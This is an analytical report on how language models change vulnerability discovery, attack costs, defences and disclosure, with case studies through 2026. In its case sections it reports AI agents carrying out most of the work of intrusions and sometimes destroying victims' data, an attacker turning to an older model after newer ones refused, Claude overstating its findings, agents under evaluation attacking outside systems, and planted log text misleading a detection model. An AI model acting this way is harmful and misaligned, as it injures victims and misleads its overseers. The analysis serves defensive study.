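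### Espionage with Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its model Claude to break into organisations. The company believes the Chinese state sponsors the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic spent ten days investigating, closed the accounts it identified and notified affected organisations.

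People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for flaws to exploiting them, whether to use stolen login details, and which data to take. Claude did most of the rest, including finding flaws in the targets' systems. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes deciding whether the attack should go ahead.

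Claude also exaggerated its results. It reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the group had to check its findings. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic could see the group's use of Claude directly, so a model almost certainly took part. Outsiders cannot verify the rest of the account, because the company named no victims and published no data that they could check. Anthropic found that the operation involved little advanced exploit development. The case is therefore better evidence that a model can save attackers labour than that it can find flaws they would have missed.

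### A zero-day intended for mass exploitation

The first reported plan for mass exploitation with a model's help became public on 11 May 2026. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), prominent criminal groups had partnered to exploit a zero-day in a popular open-source system administration tool. The flaw let an attacker bypass the second step of a two-step login, but the attacker still needed a valid user name and password, which would have limited the number of victims.

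Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit, but it knows of no successful use. It told the program's maker about the flaw, and the maker issued a patch. Google thinks its intervention may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered the attack, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

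Google has "high confidence" that the criminals used a model both to find the flaw and to exploit it, though it does not believe they used its own model, Gemini. It bases this on the exploit code, which was written like a textbook example, with many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. The code's style is good evidence that a model wrote it but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the exploit. Google adds that the flaw was a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, a kind of error that models are better at finding than fuzzers are, though people find such errors too.

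Google also reported that APT45, a group associated with North Korea, sent a model thousands of requests to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. A group with suspected links to China used agents against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian security company, but Google did not report whether the group got into either. Other attackers were experimenting with an archive of old bug-bounty reports, though Google did not connect any particular discovery to it.

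### Flaws that defenders found first

Attackers have also exploited flaws that defenders found with AI and then disclosed. An agent built by the security firm Hacktron AI found a flaw in BeyondTrust software without human help, and the flaw became public in February 2026. Greig reports that one group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. They stole data and installed malicious software on victims' systems. Google cited this case when it suggested that attackers may be using AI to exploit published flaws quickly, but Greig's account contains no evidence that any of the six groups used AI.

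A much larger wave of attacks followed in July against WordPress, the most widely used software for running websites. Adam Kues of the security company Searchlight Cyber found the weakness with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for $25, according to Kues (2026), *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE*. The weakness combined two flaws and gave an anonymous attacker full control of a site. WordPress released fixes on 17 July and forced sites to update automatically. Security firms saw attacks begin within hours, according to Constantin (2026), *Hackers are mass-exploiting two WordPress vulnerabilities*.

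Constantin also reports that AI was helping the attackers build exploits, and that millions of sites might still be exposed four days after the fix. Constantin does not say how many sites the attackers actually took over, and the forced updates probably protected many sites.

### Agents against online shops

Two campaigns in the autumn of 2026 are the clearest examples of agents carrying out large-scale attacks. Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit described the first on 22 September, after Gambit obtained a server that the attacker had used. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reports that the attacker's agents started 105 attack projects between 10 and 15 September and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. Gambit believes the campaign had affected at least tens of other companies since July.

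The agents took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two companies and added code to five companies' websites to steal card details. They also gained some access at a large hospitality company and a major US airline. In some breaches, the agents destroyed the victims' data while trying to remove traces of the attack.

A person chose the general direction and gave short instructions, usually only a few for each target. The agents did almost everything else, and in most successful cases they gained access in less than a day. The attacks differed between companies because the agents looked for whatever weakness each target had. Much of the work ran on Chinese models, including open-weight ones. The attacker also used an older Anthropic model after newer ones refused the requests.

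The $25 in Sela's title is the average cost of a scan, not of a breach. It comes from the attacker's own accounts, in which 101 completed scans cost an average of $25.46 each, ranging from $3.13 to $79.31. Many scans led to no breach. Gambit estimates that the models cost $12,000 to $18,000 for the whole campaign, or about $440 to $670 for each of the 27 known victims. Gambit believes there were many more victims, so the true cost per breach is probably much lower.

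Gambit had stronger evidence than most investigators have. It found stolen data on the server and confirmed that some victims' websites contained the card-stealing code. For other victims it relied on logs and the agents' own claims, which were accurate wherever Gambit could check them. Sela calls the findings interim and warns that they may contain errors. A later Reuters article gives the number of companies as 25 instead of 27, without explaining the difference.

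Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes the second campaign. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge had watched a Chinese-speaking attacker's agents at work since early October. In about three weeks from 25 September, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites, mostly online shops, and succeeded at more than 100 companies. The attacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Successful attacks typically lasted about 23 hours. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly 30 years, was impressed by how the agents had solved some of the problems.

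Fagerland estimated that the models cost $5,000, or about $50 per successful attack. Roughly one in twelve attempts succeeded, so each attempt cost about $4. Nobody could check the estimate against the attacker's records because they contained no totals for model use, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026).

The figure of more than 100 companies also depends heavily on the attacker's records. EconoTimes reports that NorForge itself confirmed one of the claimed intrusions. Reuters identified the victims from the records and contacted them. The farm-equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and two smaller businesses acknowledged incidents. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a supplier's website. Deere saw no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and SharkNinja said the affected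 site held only product-support material. Reuters could not establish how much data, if any, the attacker took. NorForge thinks the attacker wanted to keep access to shops' payment systems for later use.

The two campaigns may be connected. Both attackers wrote in Chinese and mostly attacked online shops, and the second campaign began three days after Gambit exposed the first. The same people could be behind both, although these similarities do not prove it.

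Claims Journal mentions several smaller cases. In August, Gambit reported that Russian-speaking extortionists had used a commercial AI tool to break into seven organisations. Fagerland saw one attacker use agents to steal a large amount of card data, and another try to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. South Korea and Japan have had well-publicised attacks that people attribute to criminals using AI.

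In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI attacked outside systems. The model-hosting company Hugging Face confirmed this, as did METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

### How much the case reports can show

Nearly all these accounts come from companies that sell AI models or protection against attacks, which choose which cases to publish, just as developers do with their own agents' findings. These companies also see only some of what attackers do. Anthropic can see how people use Claude, but it cannot see an attacker running an open-weight model on a private computer. Fagerland found about two dozen malicious operations by searching for attackers who had accidentally left their control software exposed to the internet, so the search would have missed more careful attackers.

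The evidence that a model took part varies too. Investigators had records of the models' activity in the espionage case and the campaigns against shops, but Google had only the finished code. Inferring a model's involvement from code will miss some cases, because attackers can remove the signs. It can also wrongly attribute code to a model, because people sometimes write textbook-style code themselves. Victims usually see the break-in but not whether a person or a model found the way in.

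Even a well-documented case seldom shows what would have happened without a model. Criminals were stealing card details from online shops long before they had agents. Sela argues that few human attackers would have been as patient or persistent, which is plausible, since one person can hardly work on dozens of companies a day. But this judgement doesn't rest on a comparison with similar attackers who lacked agents.

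The cases also can't be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many attackers tried to use models and failed, or how many succeeded unnoticed. Lbath and colleagues don't rate these attacks, because their scales cover an agent's work only up to proving that a flaw is real.

### Whether mass exploitation has happened yet

Several cases meet part of the description of mass exploitation through flaws that a model discovered. The table compares them with MOVEit.

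| Case | Who found the flaws | Who carried out the attacks | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOVEit, 2023 | people | people | over 2,700 organisations affected |
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | a model | mostly a model | a handful |
| BeyondTrust, February 2026 | a defender's agent | six groups; use of AI unknown | no count |
| Criminals' zero-day, May 2026 | probably a model, with people | nobody, as far as Google knows | none |
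| WordPress, July 2026 | a researcher with a model | many attackers, some reportedly with AI | no count |
| Online shops, September 2026 | mostly agents | mostly agents | at least 27 companies in six days |
| Online shops, October 2026 | agents | agents | over 100 companies |

The WordPress case counts as mass exploitation if the term means attacks on many organisations through the same flaw. A model helped find the flaw, and attackers targeted sites across the internet within hours of the fix. The harm remains uncertain without a count of compromised sites. News reports of "mass" attacks are not always reliable. In covering an October flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reported mass activity soon after the patch, while SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* did not.

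The campaigns against shops also qualify if the term covers attacks on many organisations through many flaws at once. The known number of victims is far below MOVEit's, although Emsisoft's count for MOVEit includes organisations that lost data through a supplier. It is unclear how many of the flaws were new. Some of the attacks may have used published flaws, since the attacker in the September campaign asked an agent about the WordPress weakness.

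Clop could attack so many organisations through MOVEit because they all relied on it, but these campaigns did not need a shared program. Agents that find a different weakness at each company can attack many organisations, and an update to one product would not stop them.

There is no confirmed case in which attackers used a model to discover a zero-day in widely used software and then breached many organisations with it. The criminals in Google's report planned such an attack, but Google found the flaw in time for the software's maker to fix it.

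## How cheap discovery changes the costs of attack and defence

In one of the campaigns against online shops, scanning a company cost the attacker about $25. Defenders can search their own software just as cheaply, but they also have to check each finding, write a fix and get users to install it. The cost of those steps has not fallen as fast.

### What a finding and a fix cost

The published prices cover different amounts of work, so the table does not show a trend.

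| Date | What the price covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | one task in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge | about $152 |
| April 2026 | one reported finding by Mythos Preview, not necessarily confirmed | at most about $417–833 |
| September 2026 | one secure fix by Claude Fable 5.1, without human review | about $10 |
| November 2026 | one Linux kernel flaw, with a working exploit and a drafted patch | about $1,280 |

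The April figure comes from *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a study of the cost of each step from suspecting a flaw to repairing it. Anthropic had reported that a thousand runs of its model cost under $20,000 and produced "several dozen" findings, which Pesoli and colleagues took to mean 24 to 48. One run that found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50. But nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of a finding has to include the failed runs.

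The most expensive item in the table is also the best confirmed. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a single run that found 948 flaws in Linux, each of which could give an ordinary user full control of a machine. The run cost $1.2 million. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents built a working exploit for every flaw. However, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of them. The run therefore cost about $1,900 for each flaw that was not already under public discussion.

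Lbath and colleagues use an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of model performance falls by a factor of 4.7 a year. At that rate, the work that cost $1,280 in November 2026 would cost about $270 a year later. The estimate applies only to work that models do.

Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, shows that the cost of generating patches leaves out the cost of reviewing them. In a test by the security company Endor Labs, Fable 5.1 produced secure fixes for 47% less than Claude Opus 5 had. It passed the functional tests 87.2% of the time but the security tests only 37.4%. Somebody therefore has to read all the patches to find the secure ones, and Haynes put the cost of this at about $7,800 for the run. Endor Labs sells security tools, so it has some interest in the conclusion.

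### Why checking costs more than suspecting

Confirming a flaw takes an agent much longer than suspecting one, because it has to trace data through the program and usually run it.

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the time spent forming and checking suspicions in 300 runs of the model Qwen3.8-Flash on open-source projects. Checking took 73.8% of the time, and checking one suspicion took 11.1 times as long as forming it. In an average run, the agent formed 32 suspicions and began to check 24. It gave up on 63% of those checks and completed about nine. The figures describe one model, and an AI agent, not a person, labelled which work was forming suspicions and which was checking them.

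The cost of running the models should fall along with model prices, but the cost of people's time will not. Pesoli and colleagues calculate the cost per real vulnerability by adding up the costs of generating candidate reports, validating them, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing those fixes, then dividing the total by the number of candidates that prove to be real. Proving a flaw's impact, for instance with an exploit, adds to the cost when a maintainer needs that proof to set priorities.

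One estimate of the cost of validating reports uses an early collaboration between Anthropic and Mozilla, in which Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports about Firefox, 22 of which described vulnerabilities. If an expert needed between half an hour and two hours per report, at $100 to $250 an hour, validation would cost $5,600 to $56,000, or $255 to $2,545 for each vulnerability. The hours and wages are assumptions because neither company published the real figures.

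A middling case shows which costs matter most. Suppose the model costs $5,000 and each report takes an hour at $150:

- Validating 112 reports costs $16,800, which brings the total to $21,800, or about $990 per vulnerability.
- If the model were free, the cost per vulnerability would fall to about $760.
- If the model still cost $5,000 but found the same 22 vulnerabilities in half as many reports, it would fall to about $610.

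In this case, a more precise model saves more than a free one. Precision depends partly on judgement, where models are still weak. In Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026), the model set up its own tests of zlib, a widely used compression library, and found bugs under conditions that the project's usual fuzzing did not create. But the security firm said the hard part was deciding which findings were serious enough to report.

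Slow repair also reduces the value of finding a flaw. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic model of bug bounties, includes the time a software maker remains exposed to a flaw it knows about. AI can shorten that time by drafting patches or lengthen it by adding reports to the queue. By June 2026, OpenAI was shifting its emphasis from finding flaws to automating patches, according to its *Daybreak* (2026).

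In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek questions whether discovery has become cheap, pointing out that brokers pay up to $9 million for an exploit that takes over a modern smartphone without any action by its owner. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells automated discovery and repair.

Pesoli and colleagues explain such prices differently. A broker's customer pays for exclusive, reliable and undetected access to a difficult target, which may require several flaws and months of work. Those prices are therefore a poor guide to the cost of finding an ordinary flaw, and can be far above the cost of finding even a valuable one. Adam Kues found the WordPress weakness of July 2026 for $25 in model fees, when brokers were paying $500,000 for an exploit of that kind. Still, if the flaws needed to attack the best-protected phones were easy to find, brokers would probably not have to keep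 paying millions.

### Are flaws sparse or plentiful?

How much a repair hinders attackers depends on how many flaws the software contains, a question the security expert Bruce Schneier raised in *The Atlantic* in 2014. If there are few, each repair removes a noticeable share of those attackers could use, but if there are a great many, attackers can simply use another. In a keynote the same year, Dan Geer proposed that the US government outbid every other buyer of flaws and publish what it bought, which makes sense only if flaws are sparse enough to buy up.

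Before language models, the evidence was mixed on whether finding and fixing flaws leaves fewer to find. Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, found no clear sign that mature software was running out of flaws and doubted that the search was worthwhile. If the supply hardly shrinks and nobody else would have found a particular flaw, publishing it may mainly help attackers target people who have not installed the fix. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Milk or Wine*, found that reports of flaws in OpenBSD declined after years of audits. But OpenBSD's developers are unusually careful about security, so other software may not follow the same pattern.

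A later study, *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Falk, 2020), found that twice as many machines could find the same flaws in half the time, but that finding more flaws in the same time required exponentially more machines. If each additional flaw doubles the number of machines needed, ten more flaws require about a thousand times as many.

The discoveries of 2026 fit Rescorla's finding, since disclosures were still rising in October and severe flaws at least ten years old were appearing several times as often as before. Mythos Preview found a long-lived flaw in OpenBSD, which weakens the case that reports there declined because flaws were running out. Reports can also fall because existing methods have found most of what they can, while many other flaws remain.

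The same distinction helps to reconcile the 2026 results with Böhme and Falk. GLM-5.3's two searches of one web service found mostly the same flaws, which fits the diminishing returns they describe. But Mozilla found over ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as with an earlier model. A new method can find flaws that would have been extremely expensive to find with the old one, but its returns then start to diminish too.

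None of this establishes how many flaws remain. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* lists their number among the unknowns that will decide whether attackers or defenders gain more. Lbath and colleagues calculate that records naming an AI system as finder grew 8.8-fold per year between July 2025 and September 2026. They also sketch a scenario in which these records peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months, but they took the date of the peak from practitioners' forecasts, so the scenario is not evidence that a peak is coming. For now, flaws are plentiful compared with the capacity to repair them, even if the total is limited.

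### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's argument also depends on how often different people find the same flaw. In a study for the research institute RAND, Ablon and Bogart (2017) estimated that others rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year. If that rate were constant, others would rediscover about 1.4% within 90 days and 25% within five years. Someone who kept a flaw secret therefore had little reason to expect anyone else to find it soon.

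This estimate may have been too low even then, because nobody can count a rediscovery that the second finder also keeps secret. Pesoli and colleagues similarly point out that an old flaw's age shows how long it went without a public fix, but that private researchers may have known about it for years.

Agents seem to make duplicate discoveries much more common. Others were already discussing a third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI found, and nearly a quarter of XBOW's judged bounty reports were duplicates. According to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks in October 2026, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

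These shares are not directly comparable with 5.7%. RAND estimated what share of the flaws in a private collection others would find over the following year, while the recent figures measure the share of new findings that somebody else already had. Searchers also concentrate on the same popular software. Even so, if many people run similar models on the same code, they are likely to find many of the same flaws. Repair is then more useful than Rescorla assumed, because an attacker would probably have found the flaw anyway.

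### A simple model of search and repair

Suppose a set of programs contains N flaws. Attackers find a share q of them. Defenders find a share p and repair a share f of what they find. If defenders are equally likely to find a flaw whether or not attackers have found it, attackers are left with N × q × (1 − p × f) flaws they can use.

With 1,000 flaws, q = 10% and p = 60%:

- Attackers find 100 flaws.
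- Defenders also find 60% of those 100, or 60.
- If defenders repair everything they find, attackers can still use 40.
- If defenders repair only a quarter, they fix 15 of the 60, and attackers can use 85.

Maintainers have fixed at most about a quarter of the reports that arrive in bulk. At that rate, even if defenders found every one of 100 flaws, attackers could still use 75. If defenders found only 60 but maintainers fixed half of those, 70 would remain.

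The assumption that attackers and defenders find flaws independently is probably wrong. They will tend to find the same flaws if they use similar models, but attackers who look in neglected places will find flaws that defenders miss. The table shows how the overlap changes the result when attackers have found 100 flaws.

| Attackers' flaws that defenders also find | Usable after full repair | Usable after repair of a quarter |
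|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 95 |
| 60 (independent finds) | 40 | 85 |
| 100 | 0 | 75 |

More overlap helps defenders, but it helps them much less when they repair little.

Both sides can also invest more in searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argued in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment by both sides would help attackers at first and defenders later. When both sides find few flaws, defenders have seldom found the ones that attackers use. Once both find nearly all the flaws, attackers know of few that defenders have missed.

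The model above behaves in the same way if both sides find the same share of the 1,000 flaws and defenders repair everything:

| Share that each side finds | Usable after full repair | Usable after repair of a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 160 | 190 |
| 40% | 240 | 360 |
| 60% | 240 | 510 |
| 80% | 160 | 640 |
| 100% | 0 | 750 |

In this model, if defenders repair every flaw they find, the number of usable flaws rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. If they repair only a quarter of what they find, the number never falls. More searching by both sides eventually helps defenders only if they repair more than half of what they find. The 2026 discoveries show that searching is increasing, but that alone does not show that it has reached the point where more searching helps defenders.

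The model assumes that all flaws are equally useful, that new code adds no new flaws, and that a flaw counts as repaired only when every user has the fix. It also leaves out timing, although an attacker may use a flaw long before it is repaired.

### Where owners and attackers have the advantage

Software owners have the source code, the tests and knowledge of how customers use the product. They also have the authority to release a fix, which can protect every user who installs it. Attackers can only search for vulnerabilities, and for most commercial products they must do so without the source code.

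Owners may also get new models first. According to the Internet Governance Project (2026), Anthropic presented its restricted release of Mythos Preview as a head start for defenders, with similar models expected to spread within 6 to 18 months. The company expected defence to dominate eventually. Several estimates put an open-weight model only about four months behind, so the head start was probably shorter than planned.

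LWN (2026) quotes a more general argument for optimism. When only people could find the most difficult flaws, an attacker could spend months looking for a single one, while the owner had to protect everything. If machines can find every flaw that people can, owners can find those flaws cheaply too, and the attacker loses this advantage. The argument is convincing for a browser maker that searches all its code and updates its users automatically, but weaker for a volunteer project that cannot keep up with the reports it already has.

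Attackers need only one usable flaw and one victim who has not installed the fix. In the first example, 4% of all flaws remain usable after full repair and 8.5% after repair of a quarter. For a product with ten flaws, the chance that attackers can use at least one is about 34% in the first case and 59% in the second. Attackers also don't have to write fixes, test them with other software or persuade anyone to install them. A false alarm leads to a failed attempt, and nobody expects them to report it properly.

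Attackers have costs beyond finding flaws, because they also need to reach a target, avoid detection and profit from what they take. They can also get in without a software flaw. Pesoli and colleagues cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which attackers first got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20% of breaches, misusing login details in 22% and phishing (tricking people with false messages) in 16%. Cheaper discovery reduces the cost of only the first of these methods, though it could lead attackers to use it more often.

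Attackers gain most clearly from devices that no longer receive updates. An old router or hospital scanner may run for years after its maker stops supporting it. Its repair rate is zero, so in the example attackers can use all 100 of the flaws they find, even those that defenders know about. If a newer product contains the same faulty code, attackers can also use the fix for that product to find the flaw in the older one.

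Cheap discovery probably helps defenders most when they control both the code and its updates, as makers of browsers and online services do. Attackers probably gain most against unsupported devices and against software whose users or volunteer maintainers apply fixes slowly.

In open-source software, the balance could shift towards defenders if the companies that depend on it paid for more than discovery. Pesoli and colleagues recommend that whoever runs the search should also validate the findings and prepare fixes before contacting maintainers. They propose measuring success by the number of fixes accepted per hour of a maintainer's time.

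### Which defences have measured benefits

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. They called the evidence strong only if the defence had improved security in large-scale use, a second organisation or several years of results had confirmed the improvement, and the evidence did not come only from a company selling the defence. The evidence was strong for one defence, moderate for six and weak for eight. The table lists ten of the 15.

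| Defence | Evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | strong | memory errors fell from 76% of Android's flaws in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | moderate | tailoring the Linux kernel to its use removed 50–85% of the attack surface |
| Separating the parts of a program | moderate | reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
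| Automatic updates | moderate | half of vulnerable machines had the patch in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual updates |
| Automatic updates of components | moderate | projects accepted 65% of them, and 3% broke the build |
| Searching one's own code | moderate | three companies released many times more fixes |
| Proofs, written with models, that code cannot crash | weak | proofs for 239 entry points in 123 libraries, for inputs of limited size |
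| Detecting intrusions with models | weak | 80% of alarms were correct over 120 days, according to the seller |
| Giving users and programs only the access they need | weak | no measurement |
| Isolating devices that get no updates | weak | no measurement |

Memory-safe languages prevent errors such as reading past the end of a stored list. This reduces the number of flaws, which helps regardless of what share of them each side finds or repairs. In the model, halving the number of flaws halves the number that attackers can use. But the Android figures give memory errors as a share of all flaws, and that share can also fall because other kinds of flaw increase. The strong evidence also concerns new code, and language models have so far translated only programs of up to a few thousand lines from the older language C into Rust, which is memory-safe.

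Removing reachable code works the same way, since attackers can't exploit a flaw in code that has been deleted. Models may reduce the work this takes. Anthropic used Claude on OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, to remove a fifth of the code that an outsider could reach before logging in. The measurements cover how much code was removed, not how many attacks this prevented.

Automatic updates raise the share of flaws that defenders repair. Separating the parts of a program limits what an attacker gains from a flaw, but does not make the flaw harder to exploit. The result for companies searching their own code is harder to interpret, because the number of fixes does not show how many flaws remain.

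A weak grade means that good measurements of a defence are missing, and the defence may still work. Isolating an old device is sensible when nobody can repair it, and giving a program less access limits what an attacker can do with it. The evidence for both is advice from practitioners or governments. The evidence for detecting intrusions with models is less encouraging. In one scenario, models that sorted alerts missed at least 40.4% of those caused by attacks, and in another study, text planted in a system's logs misled a model.

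Lbath and colleagues found that nobody had tested any of the 15 against attackers who use language models. There is a small piece of evidence from Mozilla. Pesoli and colleagues report that Firefox engineers read their own agents' logs and saw the models repeatedly try to get past the browser's protections by a route that an earlier design change had blocked.

Zhang and colleagues tested a defence on agents. Because agents spend most of their time checking suspected flaws, the defence adds decoys to programs. These are passages of code that resemble known flaws but can do no harm, because the dangerous step runs only under a condition that no input can satisfy. In one version, the condition requires a number whose square leaves a particular remainder when divided by a very large number. The defender makes the large number by multiplying two secret primes, and chooses a remainder that no square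 leaves. Anyone with the primes can quickly confirm that no square leaves it, but there is no known fast way to do so without them.

Zhang and colleagues put five decoys into each of 70 test cases from 33 open-source projects, and gave agents up to three hours to search each one. Five models found 38.7% to 60.4% fewer real flaws than they did without decoys. When the researchers warned one model that there might be decoys, it still found 37.2% fewer. The decoys made the source code 13.8% longer and slowed the programs by less than 1%.

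An attacker with more time could still find the real flaws, so decoys give maintainers longer to repair them but do not remove the need for repair. Decoys would also waste the time of outside researchers who search the same code to help. Some of those researchers, or their agents, might report a decoy as a real flaw, which would give the maintainers another false report to answer.

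## The debate over how found flaws should be disclosed

Coordinated disclosure usually gives a maintainer 90 days to release a fix before the details of a flaw become public. If the fix comes sooner, Anthropic publishes the details about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. Users can do little about a flaw they haven't heard of, so keeping it secret makes sense only if attackers are unlikely to find it during the wait.

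### Why common tools weaken the case for waiting

The risk that someone else will find an undisclosed flaw depends on how many people are searching, so it can be high even though RAND estimated that others rarely rediscover a private zero-day. For example, if 50 teams search independently and each has a 2% chance of finding a particular flaw within 90 days, the chance that at least one of them finds it is 64%.

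Teams that use similar models do not search independently, so once one agent has found a flaw, other people's agents are more likely to find it too.

Duplicate discoveries also make flaws harder to keep secret. Katie Moussouris argues in *PHP2Shell* (2026) that every new finder becomes another party to the embargo (the agreement to keep a flaw secret until a set date) and raises the odds of a leak. She helped coordinate one of the first large embargoes, in 2008, after Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about it in public, but a security company accidentally published the details 13 days after the patches came out. So embargoes failed long before language models could find flaws, though fewer people then had the skill to act on a hint.

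### The PHP embargo of October 2026

PHP runs some 70% of websites, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (2026). In 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit, a PHP developer noticed signs of another. The security team thought an attacker might be able to exploit it, but nobody found a way. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that every possible fix had drawbacks, such as breaking existing software. The team needed consensus to choose one, and work stalled and restarted for months. The foundation, which pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

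On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif, which was auditing PHP through OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported that an outsider could use the problem to run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day, and the security company Wiz did so on 24 August. By the foundation's dates, all three reports came within two weeks. Moussouris's account can be read as dating OpenAI's first report to 18 September, which would stretch that period to nearly six weeks, but the foundation says OpenAI sent only further ways to exploit the flaw that day. OpenAI financed Calif's audit, so the two were not entirely separate finders.

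PHP planned to release fixes for this flaw and a related one on 22 October, 72 days after the first report and well within the usual 90. The table shows how the embargo broke down, based on the foundation's and Moussouris's accounts, a summary by Amazon's security chief, CJ Moses, and GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a log of attacks on the security company's decoy machines.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
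|---|---|
| 12 October | PHP reserves two CVE identifiers |
| 17 October | somebody tries to exploit the flaws on one of Amazon's decoy machines |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | the identifiers begin to circulate online |
| 20 October, later | PHP announces the release and brings it forward a day; half an hour later, Calif posts a video of an exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | the software distributor Chainguard publishes packages that contain the fix |
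| 21 October, 08:36 | GreyNoise first sees someone scanning for the flaws |
| 21 October, 13:48 | the first of the two CVE records appears |
| 26 October | CISA adds both flaws to the KEV catalogue |
| 28 October | an attack first succeeds on a GreyNoise decoy |

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the identifiers circulated, so that leak cannot explain it. The attacker may have learned of the flaws from someone inside the embargo or found them independently. Amazon does not know which, because the traffic came through a commercial anonymisation network. More attempts followed in the hours before the release, and they varied enough that Amazon suspects several attackers. Amazon's data are good evidence that outsiders knew something before the fix. However, according to Riley (2026), in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says*, nobody knows whether any of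 these early attempts would have worked on a real system.

Chainguard, which had received the patch under embargo as a distributor, caused the main dispute by releasing its packages more than six hours before the agreed time. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said the company follows coordinated disclosure unless there is evidence of active attacks, and that exploits had appeared. The PHP Foundation replied that its team had found no working public exploit, and called the release a unilateral break of the embargo. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, also argues that the exploit reports Lorenc relied on do not hold up.

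Amazon's finding that somebody had already attempted an attack gives Lorenc some support. But the early release protected only Chainguard's customers, while anyone who obtained the packages could study the fix before other distributors could offer one. GreyNoise saw the first scan 55 minutes later, though the release may not have prompted it, because the identifiers and Calif's video were already public. Lorenc stood by the decision but apologised for the extra stress on PHP's maintainers.

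Lorenc also gave the clearest example of how little someone with a good model needs to know to find a flaw. One of the researchers had mentioned that a PHP bug was coming, and Lorenc's team found the same bugs that night with a frontier model. This is Lorenc's own account, and it is unclear what else the team knew. If it is accurate, keeping the details secret gave very little protection once others knew the flaw existed.

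Most of the attacks came after the official release. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and millions by the end of the day. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported that governments and companies took websites offline. By 22 October, a WordPress security firm had blocked more than 74,000 attempts and probes, with no confirmed compromise among the more than 5 million sites it protects.

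Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that later attacks on targets in four countries compromised 24 firewalls and led to a breach of a network linked to the US government. Whittaker nevertheless judged on 30 October that defenders had largely averted mass website hacks. The embargo leaked, but it lasted long enough for PHP to have a fix ready when the mass attacks began.

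Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* that someone disclosed another serious PHP flaw two days after the October release, and that users were still waiting for its patch on the morning of 19 November. That day's release fixed seven critical flaws and corrected an incomplete fix from October (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

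### Handling flaws in public

Linux kernel developers have gone furthest in abandoning secrecy. They treat a flaw found with a language model as already public because they assume others with similar models can find it too.

That assumption is too strong for some flaws. Only a third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents found were already under public discussion. For the rest, an open report might have been how attackers first learned of them. Supporters of the rule can reply that attackers do not announce what they find, so the share already known could be higher than a third. Secrecy also leads finders to send duplicates, because they can't see each other's private reports, and it limits work on a fix to a small group.

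The reply is convincing for a flaw that an ordinary search would find overnight, but weaker for one that took an expensive search with a model few people can use. The rule treats both alike. It also depends on finders' honesty, since someone who wants an embargo can leave out that they used a model.

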